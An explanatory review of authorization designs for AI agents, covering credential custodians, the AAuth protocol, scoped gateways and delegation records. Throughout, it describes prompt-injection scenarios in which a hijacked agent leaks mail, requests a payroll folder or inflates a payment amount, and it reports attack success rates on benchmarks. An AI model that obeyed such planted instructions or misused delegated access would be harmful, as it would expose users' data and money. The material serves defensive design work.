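Approving every request is SUDP's strictest setting, but Alice can reduce the number of approvals in two ways. She can sign a list of operations at once, such as ten messages, if her phone displays all ten. She can also sign a standing grant, which allows repeated use until it expires. Yu and colleagues suggest standing grants for low-risk work, such as reading an inbox, and single approvals for more serious actions.

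Under a standing grant, a hijacked planner can act repeatedly without asking, but only within the grant and through the custodian. If the grant covers Alice's inbox, the planner can read all her mail. Calls that use none of her secrets, such as public web searches, do not go through the custodian, so the planner could leak her mail by putting it in search queries.

**Responses can contain secrets.** SUDP guarantees that the result will not include anything from the custodian's store, but the service's reply may contain other sensitive data. If Alice approves a request to create a new API key, the reply will normally contain that key, and the agent then holds a reusable credential. With a simple proxy, the agent can even receive the original token, because some test services reply with a copy of the request. When the custodian signs something for the agent, the approval must specify the exact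 message and the intended recipient, or the agent might be able to use the signature elsewhere.

**The custodian is an attractive target.** It stores secrets for many services, and SUDP decrypts the whole store to retrieve one secret. An attacker who controls the custodian while it sends Alice's message to Bob can therefore copy her other secrets too. A standing grant makes this worse because the custodian keeps the unlocking key until the grant expires. If Alice has several passkeys, the default setup also exposes each passkey's unlocking key to the custodian whenever it opens the store.

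If Alice loses every registered passkey, nobody can recover the store. Yu and colleagues recommend registering a spare and advise against keeping a master key on the server, because anyone who stole both the key and the stored data could decrypt everything.

### Approving a session instead

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) describe a custodian, MiniScope, that asks for approval less often. It sits between the agent and the user's online services and keeps the real credentials. The agent submits a plan of the calls it expects to make, and MiniScope asks the user to approve any missing permissions the plan needs. The user can choose "Always allow", "Allow once", "Allow this session" or "Don't allow", much as on a phone. The agent receives a session token. For each call, MiniScope checks the permissions recorded for that token and, if the call is allowed, forwards it with the real credential.

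The permissions come from each service's OAuth scopes, the named bundles of actions that an application can request. Different scopes often permit the same action. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 available methods work with more than one. MiniScope has to choose the cheapest combination that covers the plan. If *x*ᵥ is 1 when it selects scope *v* and 0 when it doesn't, it minimises

Σᵥ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

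on the condition that every planned call has at least one selected scope that permits it. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows. By this measure, a scope for one kind of deletion is cheaper than a scope for ten kinds of reading, although developers can substitute another measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether there is always a single cheapest combination. If two combinations tie, the choice between them is arbitrary, even if one would be riskier for the user.

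The researchers also used this method to check the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connections to other services requested in 2025. They found six cases where a connection requested more than its advertised features needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested access to 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. It could have changed or deleted email, although it offered only read access.

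In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the simulated user's habits. One simulated user, a language model instructed to be careful about security, had to confirm a quarter as often as it would have if each method needed separate approval. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the time a task took, not counting the time the user spent deciding. All the requests were synthetic, and the study did not test whether real people read the prompts.

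Approval by session gives less protection in the message example. If Alice lets the planner send messages for "this session" so that it can write to Bob, a hijacked planner can also write to Mallory without another prompt. Zhu and colleagues don't guarantee protection against attacks that stay within an approved permission. They suggest checking recipients as an optional extension, but keep the standard permissions broad because too many detailed prompts could lead people to approve everything.

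The permission also lasts longer than the agent needs it. *CreepScope* (2026) describes the excess at step *t* as *A*ₜ \ *P*ₜ₊, where *A*ₜ is the set of permissions that the agent can use at that step and *P*ₜ₊ is the set that it needs for that step and all later ones. If the planner sends its only message at 10:05 and the session lasts until noon, permission to send is part of the excess for nearly two hours. With a single-use approval, the permission ends when the custodian sends the message.

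MiniScope's session token is itself a bearer token, although only MiniScope accepts it. A thief who copied the token and could reach MiniScope could use it until the session ended. MiniScope can run on Alice's own computer, and if it accepts no outside connections, the stolen token is useless on any other computer.

### Withdrawing approval

With a simple proxy, Alice's company can remove the messaging service from the list, and the planner's next request fails. The company can also replace the token without changing the agents that use it.

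When each approval covers one operation, Alice usually has nothing to withdraw. To change the planner's access from "edit" to "read", she refuses its next request to edit, and the reader can continue as before. The exception is an approval the custodian has not yet used. If the planner carries the encrypted approval, it can wait a few minutes and submit the approval just before *r* expires, even if Alice has changed her mind.

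Standing grants are harder to withdraw. The SUDP paper explains how to revoke a passkey but not how to cancel a single standing grant. Changing the encryption keys is a crude way to do it. When Alice uses her passkey to add a secret or change the keys, the custodian also replaces the unlocking key for that passkey. The older key inside a standing grant then stops working, so the update should end every standing grant she approved with that passkey, including any she wanted to keep. A custodian could cancel one grant without ending the others by keeping a list of cancelled grants and checking it before each use.

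In MiniScope, Alice revokes a permission by editing its entry in the main record. But each session starts with its own copy of her earlier permissions, and Zhu and colleagues do not say whether an edit to the main record also changes the copies. If it doesn't, a planner could keep its old access until its session ends. To pass the edit test, MiniScope would have to update running sessions too, or check the main record at every call.

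## What changes when a person or organisation keeps the authority record?

A custodian can control how Alice's agents use her secrets, but each online service still keeps its own settings for what those secrets permit. If she uses ten services, she has ten settings pages to check. Participant-held designs put her decisions on a server that acts on her behalf, and services rely on that server when an agent requests access. An organisation can use the same design for its staff and their agents.

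AAuth, the draft protocol for agents, lets each person choose a Person Server for this purpose. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) argues that OAuth, which Hardt co-wrote, suits programs whose developers register them with each service in advance, whereas agents discover the services they need as they work.

### Roles and kinds of access

AAuth has five main roles, and one company can fill several of them:

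- The **person** is the user or organisation that answers for the agent's actions.
- The **agent provider** gives each running agent its own identity.
- The **Person Server** represents the person to everyone else.
- The **resource** is the service that the agent wants to use.
- The **access server**, which is optional, applies the resource's policy for it.

Each service chooses how much it needs to know before it responds to an agent, and it can choose differently for different operations. Version 11 of the draft, from September 2026, has five access modes:

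| Mode | What the service learns | Who establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which agent is asking | The agent provider |
| Resource-managed | Which person the agent acts for | The service's own login or consent page |
| Person identity | Which person the agent acts for | The Person Server |
| Person Server authorisation | The person, and what they agreed to | The Person Server |
| Federated authorisation | The person, and a decision under the service's policy | The access server |

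The Person Server doesn't take part in access decisions in the first two modes, so Alice's central record covers only access through the other three.

Version 10 had four modes and lacked "person identity". Zagidulin and Caballero reviewed that version and found that its agent identity mode relies on ambient authority. Person identity, which was added later, seems to have the same weakness. A person token identifies whom the agent acts for and contains no permissions, but Hardt acknowledges that holding one is enough to get access to a service that requires nothing more.

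### One request from start to finish

Suppose Alice wants her planner to finish a project report, and she has already linked her account at the folder service to her Person Server. With Person Server authorisation, the request goes as follows:

1. The planner creates a signing key. Its agent provider issues an agent token that ties the key to the planner's identity, normally for no more than 24 hours.
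2. The planner sends the Person Server a description of the job, called a mission, and names the folder service. Alice approves the mission, and the server returns a person token for that service.
3. The planner shows the person token to the folder service and asks for permission to edit. The service returns a signed resource token that states who is asking for what.
4. The planner sends both tokens to the Person Server, with a sentence explaining why it needs access. The server compares the request with the mission and the planner's earlier requests, and asks Alice if necessary.
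5. The Person Server issues an auth token for editing, valid for an hour at most.
6. The planner attaches the auth token to each request and signs the request with its key. The folder service checks both and makes the change without contacting the Person Server.

Ordinary OAuth has no equivalent of the resource token in step 3. The folder service signs this token, so an attacker cannot get Alice's approval for one service and use it at another.

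By step 6, the planner holds a private key and several signed tokens. AAuth therefore changes who makes the decision, but the agent still holds a copy of that decision. Like other designs that bind tokens to a key, AAuth passes the theft test only if something outside the agent holds the key. Otherwise, a thief who copied the whole agent could use its current tokens and request new ones until the agent token expired or the provider revoked it.

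### What a mission controls

A mission is written in ordinary language, such as "Finish the project report by Friday and show me a draft before sending it." The Person Server stores the approved text and calculates a hash of it, which later tokens for the job include. If the text were altered, it would no longer match the hash. *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer*, a commentary on an earlier draft, describes missions as a meaningful change because the protocol had covered only agents' identities, their keys and the exchange of tokens.

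While deciding, Alice can ask the planner questions through the server, such as why it needs to edit files. Hardt recommends a limit of five rounds of questions. The planner has an incentive to make its request sound harmless, so the server must display the planner's explanation separately from the service's own description of the access.

If the job changes, the planner can propose an update. The Person Server can accept it or refer it to Alice, and it keeps both the original text and the updates. A series of small updates can expand a mission until it covers something Alice would have refused at the start. Hardt therefore advises servers to show her the whole history with each request to approve another update.

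The mission can also list tools that the planner may use without asking again, but nothing in the protocol enforces this list. The planner can ask a Person Server about actions that involve no outside service, such as running a local program, but a hijacked planner can act without asking. Hardt describes the auth token as the protocol's only hard control, and it covers only remote services.

### When Alice changes her mind

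Suppose the planner holds an auth token for editing when Alice changes its permission to "read". The Person Server can immediately refuse new requests to edit, but to stop the existing token, it has to send a revocation to the folder service. If that succeeds, the planner's next edit fails, and the planner can apply for a token that permits only reading. If the folder service doesn't accept revocations, the planner can keep editing until the token expires.

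| Token | Issued by | Longest lifetime | Where a revocation has to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent token | Agent provider | 24 hours (recommended) | The Person Server |
| Person token | Person Server | 1 hour | The service, and any access server that received it |
| Resource token | The service | 5 minutes (recommended) | The server due to act on it |
| Auth token | Person Server or access server | 1 hour | The service |

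A service that accepts agent tokens directly cannot detect that the provider has revoked one, so that access can last a full day. Hardt advises anyone who needs to stop agents immediately to issue shorter-lived tokens instead of relying on revocation. AAuth fails the strict form of the edit test because the folder service checks a token at each request rather than Alice's record. But every renewal goes back to the Person Server, so her edit takes effect within an hour even if the revocation never arrives.

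Revoking the planner's token for editing doesn't have to affect the reader's access. If the reader is a sub-agent of the planner, it has its own key and its own token for reading, which the planner obtained for it. The planner can still renew the reader's token because the planner still has permission to read. If Alice dismisses the planner altogether, the reader's next renewal fails, but its existing token may work for up to another hour unless the server revokes that too.

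Hardt has left the standard commands for viewing and ending a mission from outside the agent to a companion specification. Until it exists, each Person Server has to provide its own controls for Alice.

### Can authority grow along a chain?

Sub-agents in AAuth cannot have sub-agents of their own. In longer chains, each service acts as an agent and requests the permission it needs next from the Person Server. It includes the token that the previous agent presented, as evidence of whom it is working for. AAuth does not require the new permission to fall within the old one. The Person Server checks each step against the mission.

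In Hardt's example, a flight booking service has to charge the traveller's card through a payment processor. Neither the traveller nor the original agent could use the processor directly, so a rule that authority may only shrink would block the payment. The rule is also hard to apply across services because each company has its own list of permissions, and software cannot tell whether "book a flight" on one list includes "charge a card" on another, or the reverse.

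Hardt doubts that fixed rules can settle questions such as whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. Earlier attempts to describe permissions in a form that every organisation's software could evaluate did not spread widely. Hardt says adoption of one of them, User-Managed Access, stalled because organisations couldn't agree on what the permissions meant.

Designers of capability systems want a guarantee that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Zagidulin and Caballero argue that agents can't escalate their own access when the system itself enforces narrowing, and that this matters more now than when only employees used a company's internal systems. They rate AAuth's narrowing as "partial". A parent agent can give its sub-agents less access than it has, but a chain of services has no such limit.

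A capability designer could also dispute the flight example, arguing that it involves two sources of authority and that each follows the rule. The booking service's right to use the processor comes from its own contract with the processor, so it is not part of the traveller's chain. The traveller only has to delegate permission to charge the card up to a certain amount, and that permission can shrink at every step.

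### A task that needs an unforeseen permission

The two approaches differ more clearly when nobody predicted what a job would need. Suppose the planner asks an outside charting service to draw graphs for Alice's report. The service turns out to need last year's figures, which are in an archive folder. Alice can read the archive, but she has not given the planner access to it.

If authority can only shrink as it is delegated, the planner has to request a new permission from Alice for last year's figures and then pass it to the charting service. Under AAuth, the charting service can send its request directly to Alice's Person Server. The server may decide that those figures are a normal part of a project report and grant the charting service a permission that the planner never had.

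Suppose an instruction planted in one of the documents tells the charting service to include everyone's salary, and the service asks for the payroll folder too.

| What the charting service asks for | If authority can only shrink | Under AAuth |
|---|---|---|
| The project folder | Allowed, if the planner passes on its permission | The Person Server decides |
| The archive, which the report needs | Refused until Alice grants it | The Person Server can allow it or ask Alice |
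| The payroll folder, because of the planted instruction | Refused until Alice grants it | Refused only if the server or Alice sees that it is out of place |

Guaranteed narrowing blocks the harmful request even if it sounds convincing, but it also blocks the useful one. Suppose Alice's agents and the services they use need 200 unforeseen permissions a month, and two of the requests come from planted instructions. With guaranteed narrowing, all 200 go to Alice. If a Person Server instead settles 180 and sends her the other 20, and one in ten of the planted requests gets through, she is interrupted a tenth as often, but a harmful request succeeds about once every five months. Just as many would succeed under guaranteed narrowing if the 200 prompts wore Alice down until she approved one in ten of the planted requests herself.

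The guarantee therefore covers what happens between Alice's decisions but does not improve the decisions themselves. AAuth depends on the Person Server's judgement, and the draft contains no measurements of how good that judgement is. Hardt expects AI systems to take over some of these decisions from people as the systems improve. Such a system would read explanations written by the agents it supervises, so an instruction that had taken over an agent could also influence the supervisor through those explanations. Under AAuth, the server should not rely on the agent's account alone when the service has supplied its own description. This would help if an agent described the payroll folder falsely, but not if it gave a plausible reason for requesting the folder.

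A Person Server could apply both methods by refusing anything outside a fixed limit and using judgement within it. AAuth permits this, but the folder service could not confirm that the server was doing it. Version 11 removed the record of earlier agents from the tokens that services read, on the grounds that a service has no relationship with those agents and cannot evaluate them. With capability certificates, the service can check the whole chain itself.

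### One record for people and agents

*Provable Authority*, written by officers of the company ChainIT, applies a similar idea to organisations and focuses on payments. Its system combines fixed limits with a way to make exceptions. The organisation keeps a versioned record of who may act for it, for what purposes and up to what amounts. An employee with authority under this record can grant part of that authority to an agent, and can restrict the agent to certain suppliers, types of payment and amounts.

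Changes to a grant appear as new entries and the old entries remain, so an auditor can find out what an agent was allowed to do on any past date. The entry is not a credential, and the system checks whether the grant is still valid each time somebody relies on it. If the finance director lowers a manager's limit, the same change can also restrict the manager's agents.

Suppose Alice's planner needs to pay a printer £300. The payment goes through these stages:

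1. The planner proposes the payment. The system puts the payer, payee, amount and other details into a standard form and calculates a hash of it.
2. The system checks the current record, along with evidence such as the result of a sanctions check, against the organisation's rules.
3. It sets aside £300 of the available budget.
4. If the payment is outside the planner's limits, a person with separate authority has to approve that exact hash, using a biometric check.
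5. The system issues a short-lived credential that works once, for this payment only.
6. The component that connects to the payment network checks the credential, the hash and the other conditions again, then uses up the credential and sends the payment.

A new payee or an unusually large amount triggers step 4. The approval covers one payment and does not widen the planner's standing grant. This is another way to handle an unforeseen need, in which somebody who already has the necessary authority permits the exception. It works well for payments, which are separate events with clear details, but approving each file would be tiresome if an agent opened hundreds of unexpected ones.

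How quickly an edit to the record takes effect depends on the organisation's rules. They can require a live check of the record for high-risk payments and allow a recent copy for low-risk ones, in which case a payment may go through just after the agent's authority to make it was withdrawn.

The credential is of little use to a thief because it permits only one payment to one payee. A separate session credential lets the planner propose payments but not make them. Malicious code running inside the planner's system could still propose payments within its limits, and the system might approve them with no person involved.

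### Two agents sharing one limit

Setting the money aside in step 3 matters when several agents use the same budget. Suppose Alice's planner and Bob's scheduling agent can both spend from a project budget with £5,000 left, and each wants to pay £3,000 at almost the same moment. If the system only reads the balance before approving each payment, this can happen:

| Step | Balance read | Result |
|---|---|---|
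| The system checks the planner's payment | £5,000 | Approved |
| The system checks the scheduler's payment | £5,000 | Approved |
| Both payments go out | | £6,000 spent, £1,000 over the limit |

Each agent obeyed its own limit, and each check was correct when the system made it. To prevent the overspend, the system has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step that no other request can interrupt. If *B* is the budget, *S* the amount already spent and *R* the amount reserved, it accepts a payment of *p* only if

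*S* + *R* + *p* ≤ *B*

and adds *p* to *R* in that same step. The planner's request raises *R* to £3,000. The scheduler's request would bring the total to £6,000, so the system refuses it or refers it to a person.

A failed payment should release its reservation. But if the connection drops and nobody knows whether the planner's payment went through, the system has to keep the £3,000 reserved until it confirms the outcome. Releasing the money early would let the scheduler's payment go ahead, and both payments might then reach the bank.

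AgentCap's gateway would need a similar running total to enforce one budget across several certificates. An organisation's own record is a natural place to keep that total, because it already covers the people who spend from that budget.

*Provable Authority* presents a specification, with versions for bank transfers, cards and stablecoins. It lists no experiment or formal proof among its contributions, and it describes ChainIT's payment platform as "intended" to enforce the rules. Hardt lists four implementations of AAuth, in TypeScript, .NET, Python and Java, but describes all of them as exploratory.

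### Depending on one server

**Privacy.** Whenever Alice's agents use a mode that involves her Person Server, the server records which services they contact and what they ask for. It doesn't record each action. If the planner uses one auth token to change 500 files, the server has a record of the token, but it has a record of the changes only if the planner reports them. Zagidulin and Caballero note that agents in such systems get little information about the rest of a chain, but only because a central server holds all of it.

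The server can hide Alice's activities from the services by giving each service a different identifier for her. This protection is incomplete because an agent signs with the same key everywhere, so services that compared keys could link its visits.

Alice could run her own Person Server, which needs only two working endpoints and can request her approval through a notification on her phone. No outside company would then see her agents' requests. But every person token names the server that issued it, so if Alice is the server's only user, its address identifies her to every service. With a large provider, the address wouldn't single her out because many customers share it, but the provider would see all her agents' requests.

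If the Person Server goes down, the folder service can still check existing tokens, so a short outage need not stop work already under way. Hardt recommends that agents renew tokens when fewer than five minutes remain. If tokens last an hour and agents renew them at evenly spread times, each agent has between 5 and 60 minutes left when an outage begins. An outage of *t* minutes, for *t* between 5 and 60, would then cut off a fraction (*t* − 5)/55 of the agents, or about 45% for a half-hour outage. Agents that need a new permission have to wait as soon as the outage begins.

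Someone who stole the Person Server's signing key could impersonate its users at every service that accepts the server, which would be much worse than stealing one agent's key. Zagidulin and Caballero conclude that AAuth moves complexity and risk onto the Person Server, which acts as a trusted intermediary.

**Trust.** A Person Server can vouch for Alice at a service with no prior connection to it. The service can then recognise her as the same person each time, but it has no evidence that anyone has verified her name or age. That is enough to open a new account, but the folder service needs better evidence before it gives an agent access to Alice's existing files. With federated authorisation, the access server can ask her to log in once and confirm which Person Server she uses, then accept that server's later requests on her behalf. The access server can also require payment or more information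 first, or refuse the request.

Hardt's main answer to these concerns is that Alice chooses her Person Server and can move to another at any time. But moving may be harder than it sounds, because services identify her by the server's address together with the identifier that server gave them. The draft forbids services from matching an identifier from one server to a record created under another. After a move, the folder service would treat Alice as a new user unless it had its own way of linking her new identity to her old account. She can change agent providers without this problem, because her Person Server stays the same.

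## What can still go wrong when the agent holds no credential?

A service can apply Alice's decisions only if it can identify the agent making the request, whether those decisions are stored on a Person Server or in a company's shared record. If it misidentifies another program as the planner, that program gets the planner's access without stealing anything.

### Identifying the agent

The system an agent runs on can identify it without a password. SPIRE, an identity system for programs in data centres, runs a helper on each machine, and any program there can request an identity from the helper. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) explains that this interface deliberately requires no login. The helper uses the operating system or container platform to check which program is calling. If the result matches the administrator's settings, the program receives a short-lived certificate.

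This method identifies a running program, which may contain more than one agent. If Alice's company runs the planner and the reader inside one program, the platform cannot tell them apart. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on Kubernetes, therefore gives every agent its own account. But Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

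A service can also identify an agent by its connection. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates when they connect, and the service attributes everything the client sends on that connection to the owner of the client's certificate. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) points out that proxies and load balancers often end the agent's connection and open their own to the service. The service may then see the proxy's identity instead of the agent's.

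If the agent's software signs each request, the signature stays intact when the request passes through the proxy. However, someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to resend it, so the signature has to cover the request's details, an expiry time and a single-use identifier.

Kasselman and colleagues require every agent to have a credential but forbid the language model any access to it. This is possible because they define an agent to include the ordinary software around the model. The model chooses an action, and the software signs the request with the agent's key. A planted instruction therefore cannot make the model reveal the key, but a thief who copies the whole program may still get it. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues.

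Identifying an agent by its surroundings moves the secret but doesn't eliminate it. A SPIRE certificate comes with a private key, which works until the certificate expires. The central server also needs a key to sign certificates, and anyone who stole that key could impersonate any agent the server identifies.

Otsuka and colleagues note that a certificate shows that a trusted program is connected, but not what it will do next. An agent can also present a valid identity while running a compromised model or using a tampered-with machine, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026). The paper recommends hardware attestation, in which a processor provides evidence of which software it has loaded. This can reveal altered software, but it can't reveal that the intended model has just read a planted instruction.

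### Two permitted actions that cause harm together

Suppose the planner is allowed to read Alice's private files and send messages outside the company. A planted instruction tells it to read the budget and send the figures to Mallory. The service identifies the planner correctly and the planner has permission for both actions, so every check succeeds. Bucci's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* calls this kind of attack "confused deputy 2.0", because a crafted text redirects the agent without breaking any access rule.

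Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes checking each action against what the agent has already done. A gateway outside the model keeps a history of the session and a scope, *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*). *R* is the set of resources the agent may use, *A* the types of action it may take, and *D* the classes of data it may handle. *X* lists pairs of action types that must not occur in the same session. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the delegator's scope with the scope set for the new agent's role:

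*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

Permissions can therefore only shrink along a chain, while prohibitions accumulate. The gateway can also prohibit longer sequences, which it checks in order. If Alice's company prohibits reading a file and sending a message outside in one session, and also prohibits a longer route through a copied file, the results are:

| What the planner tries to do | Result |
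|---|---|
| Read a file, then message a colleague | Allowed |
| Read a file, then message someone outside | The gateway refuses the message |
| Read a file, write a copy elsewhere, then message a colleague | The gateway refuses the message |
| Read a file in one session, then message someone outside in another | Allowed |

Muruaga acknowledges the gap in the last row. The gateway could keep the history permanently, but then a planner that had once read a file could never write to anyone outside the company.

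Each session also has budgets that limit, for example, the number of delegation steps, the number of irreversible actions and the total "blast radius", a score for how much damage the agent's actions could do. A sub-agent starts with its parent's usage already counted against its budgets. Muruaga proves that a sub-agent can never reach more resources than its parent. It could still reach just as many, because the theorem doesn't require the parent to withhold any.

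Before allowing an action, the gateway also confirms the agent's place in the chain and checks that the request belongs to the current task. It compares the action with the task description that the user's side fixed at the start, requires a single-use approval for high-impact actions, and makes sure it can log the action.

### What the composition result assumes

Muruaga's main theorem is that no sequence of allowed actions can produce a prohibited outcome. Suppose private data can leave the company only if an agent both reads a file and sends a message outside. If that pair is in *X*, the gateway will refuse whichever action the agent tries second, so the outcome cannot occur. The proof assumes that:

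- every prohibited outcome needs at least two types of action (the scope has to deal with harmful single actions)
- *X* contains at least one necessary pair for every prohibited outcome
- the gateway handles requests one at a time, since two sub-agents could otherwise each complete half of a pair at the same moment
- *X* does not change during the session

A user's task can also require a prohibited pair of actions. If Alice asks the planner to read a report and email it to a client, her company has to exempt that pair for the session. The theorem then no longer covers a planted instruction to email the report to Mallory, so the gateway has to rely on its other checks, such as asking Alice to approve the message.

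A rule that forbids a pair of actions applies in either order, so it can block harmless work. A planner that has sent a meeting invitation to a client could not read a file afterwards. If the rules treat all reading as one type of action, opening a public web page would prevent the planner from sending messages outside for the rest of the session. Finer categories reduce this problem but take more work to define.

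### How well Bounded Agents worked

Muruaga tested the gateway on the assumption that an attacker already controls the model. For the InjecAgent collection, the test checked whether the gateway would block the harmful tool call in each of 1,054 cases. For AgentDojo, a program inserted the harmful call after the agent's first legitimate one, in 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack. The success rates of the attacks were:

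| Test | Type of attack | Without the gateway | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money out | 75% to 100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The InjecAgent rates start at 100% because the test supplies the harmful call itself. They cannot be compared with AgentCap's results on the same collection, where a real model could ignore the planted instruction.

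The gateway was much better at blocking theft than direct harm because the theft cases combine two actions. Many direct attacks need only one action, which the agent already has permission to take, so the history gives the gateway no reason to refuse it. To stop them, the gateway would also have to check details such as the recipient or the amount.

The results depend heavily on how complete the rules are. When Muruaga removed a single pair from *X*, the success rate of data theft in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. In AgentDojo, 18 attacks succeeded despite the gateway. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. The other four deleted files after reading, a combination the rules did not prohibit.

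The gateway also interfered with legitimate work. Across 949 AgentDojo combinations, the agent's completion rate for user tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. In the banking tasks, completion fell from 68.8% to 58.8% even with the simulated approvals. The checks usually took well under a millisecond, excluding network delay.

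Each group of AgentDojo tasks needed three to seven prohibited pairs and two to eight longer sequences. Muruaga wrote these rules for the tests and corrected faulty ones before the final runs. The zeros in the table therefore show that suitable rules can stop a fully hijacked agent from sending data out, but a company would have to anticipate the harmful combinations in its own work.

### When a lookup finds the wrong permission

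A check can also approve a request because of an unrelated permission. Zagidulin and Caballero conclude that neither Cedar nor AuthZEN resists confused deputies on its own. Both accept any permission that lets the requester use the resource, so the reader could still open a salary file for Alice's planner under the finance department's rule.

The criticism applies to a useful feature of Cedar, whose decisions can draw on rules from any number of sources. An agent can therefore use permissions from several departments without switching accounts, but all of those permissions are then available for every request, whoever started it. Zagidulin and Caballero note that AuthZEN's extension for tool calls makes the authorization query more accurate but does not change whose permissions are used to decide it. They accept that a rule can include conditions about the request, but consider this a remedy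 for particular cases rather than general protection.

*Delegation as Data* (2026), a blog post from several months before their report, shows how much such conditions can do. In its demonstration, an agent called OpenClaw creates a delegation record before it starts a sub-agent. The record lists the permitted actions and can limit file paths, commands and time. When the sub-agent tries to act, the enforcement point:

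1. finds the delegation record for the sub-agent's session
2. checks that the record has not expired and covers the action
3. adds the record's limits to the request
4. asks Cedar for a decision, identifying the requester as a sub-agent

Cedar's rules stay the same, and only the information supplied with each request changes. If Alice's company used this method, the record for the reader's session for her would cover only the project folder. The enforcement point would refuse a request for the payroll folder, even though the reader could open that folder in a session for the finance department.

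That largely answers the criticism, provided that each session serves one person's task and the surrounding software determines which session a request belongs to. If the reader could choose the session, a planted instruction could lead it to name the finance session. If one session handled work for both Alice and the finance department, their permissions could mix again, which is the problem Gallo describes for certificates.

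The demonstration also lets the main agent decide how much authority to delegate. The main agent cannot pass on authority it lacks, but if hijacked, it could give a sub-agent all the authority it has. *Delegation as Data* leaves approving delegations to a separate process.

Other designs add different facts to the check. *Cedar Authorization*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, includes a sample rule that lets an agent send email only while it has made fewer than five calls in the session. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that links every tool call to the person who most recently authorised the session.

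*Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends that Kubernetes check a request against the permissions of the person the agent acts for, and log both identities. Alice has no access to payroll, so this check would refuse the reader's request. The check would not help if she did have access, because it allows anything she may do, whether or not the task needs it.

### A valid signature on a changed amount

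Agents further along a chain often cannot consult the record of the person who started it, so they rely on evidence that arrives with the request. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested what such evidence proves. They built a medical reimbursement process with synthetic medical data and Agent2Agent, a protocol for exchanging messages and tasks between agents. A client starts the claim, a patient's agent authorises it, a hospital's agent validates it, and an insurer's agent decides whether to pay.

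The researchers added protection in layers. The first was signed information about the immediate sender. The next was evidence of what the patient's agent had authorised, including the maximum amount, the treatment and the intended chain of agents. A keyed hash, made with a secret that several of the agents shared, protected this evidence. The last layer was a signature on each request, made with the sender's own private key.

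| Protection | Median processing time | Message size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| Information about the sender | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| Plus evidence of authorisation | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| Plus a signature on each request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

These times come from 100 runs of each setup on one computer and exclude network delays. The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including impersonation, altered messages, expired evidence and attempts to reuse an old request. The attack that succeeded added reimbursement approval to the permissions that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent. The check accepted the change because it compared only the order of the agents and the final destination, not the permissions at each step. However, this test covered only one component. In a complete request, an outsider could not have made the same change without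 the shared secret.

In a separate experiment, Donno and colleagues assumed that the hospital's agent was dishonest. The agent raised the maximum amount from €120 to €9,000, used the shared secret to update the evidence, and signed the request with its own genuine key. The request passed every check at the insurer.

The keyed hash had worked correctly, but it proved only that someone with the shared secret had produced the evidence. Anyone with the secret could both check evidence and create it. The hospital's agent had the secret, so the hash could not prove that the patient's agent had authorised €9,000. The signature on the request proved only that the hospital's agent had sent it.

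A macaroon would prevent the change, because the hospital's agent would never receive the original key. The patient's agent could also sign the amount with its own private key, and the hospital's agent could not forge that signature. If the insurer could access the patient's authority record, it would find the amount of €120 there.

The experiment used a fixed chain of four known agents. It did not test agents that choose partners as they work, or copies of one request that arrive at the same moment.

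### A wrong entry in the record

Looking up the amount helps only if the record is correct. A shared record lets Alice change every later decision with one edit, but an attacker or a careless administrator can do the same. If an administrator means to let all staff edit a folder but includes all agents by mistake, every service will apply the mistake once it receives the edit. By contrast, a mistaken certificate affects only the agent that receives it and any agents it delegates to.

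Zagidulin and Caballero observe that in a Cedar system, the administrator of the policy store is accountable for every permission, because the store contains no signed proof that Alice authorised the planner. They also warn that policy stores in browsers and on devices and gateways may each hold a full copy of the rules, so anyone who can read one copy can learn who has access to what. A company can limit this exposure by giving each store only the rules it needs.

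An intruder who breaks into a custodian can steal the credentials it holds. SANS, a security training organisation, describes an attack on LiteLLM, software that holds API keys for dozens of AI services. The attackers took API keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. A record of permissions need not contain any keys, but an intruder who can write to it can authorise an agent by adding it to the list.

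**Separated duties** make it harder for anyone to make a bad edit alone. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) notes that companies already divide sensitive work between employees, and that software can enforce the same principle by requiring independent approval. But if every edit needed a second person's approval, Alice would have to wait for a colleague before she could stop a hijacked agent.

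It would make more sense to require approval only for edits that give an agent more access. Muruaga describes a system, Progent, that automatically checks each change to an agent's rules, applies it immediately if it only narrows access, and otherwise asks for approval. The remaining risk is that one person could stop all the agents by deleting every agent's permissions, which would disrupt work but wouldn't expose Alice's files.

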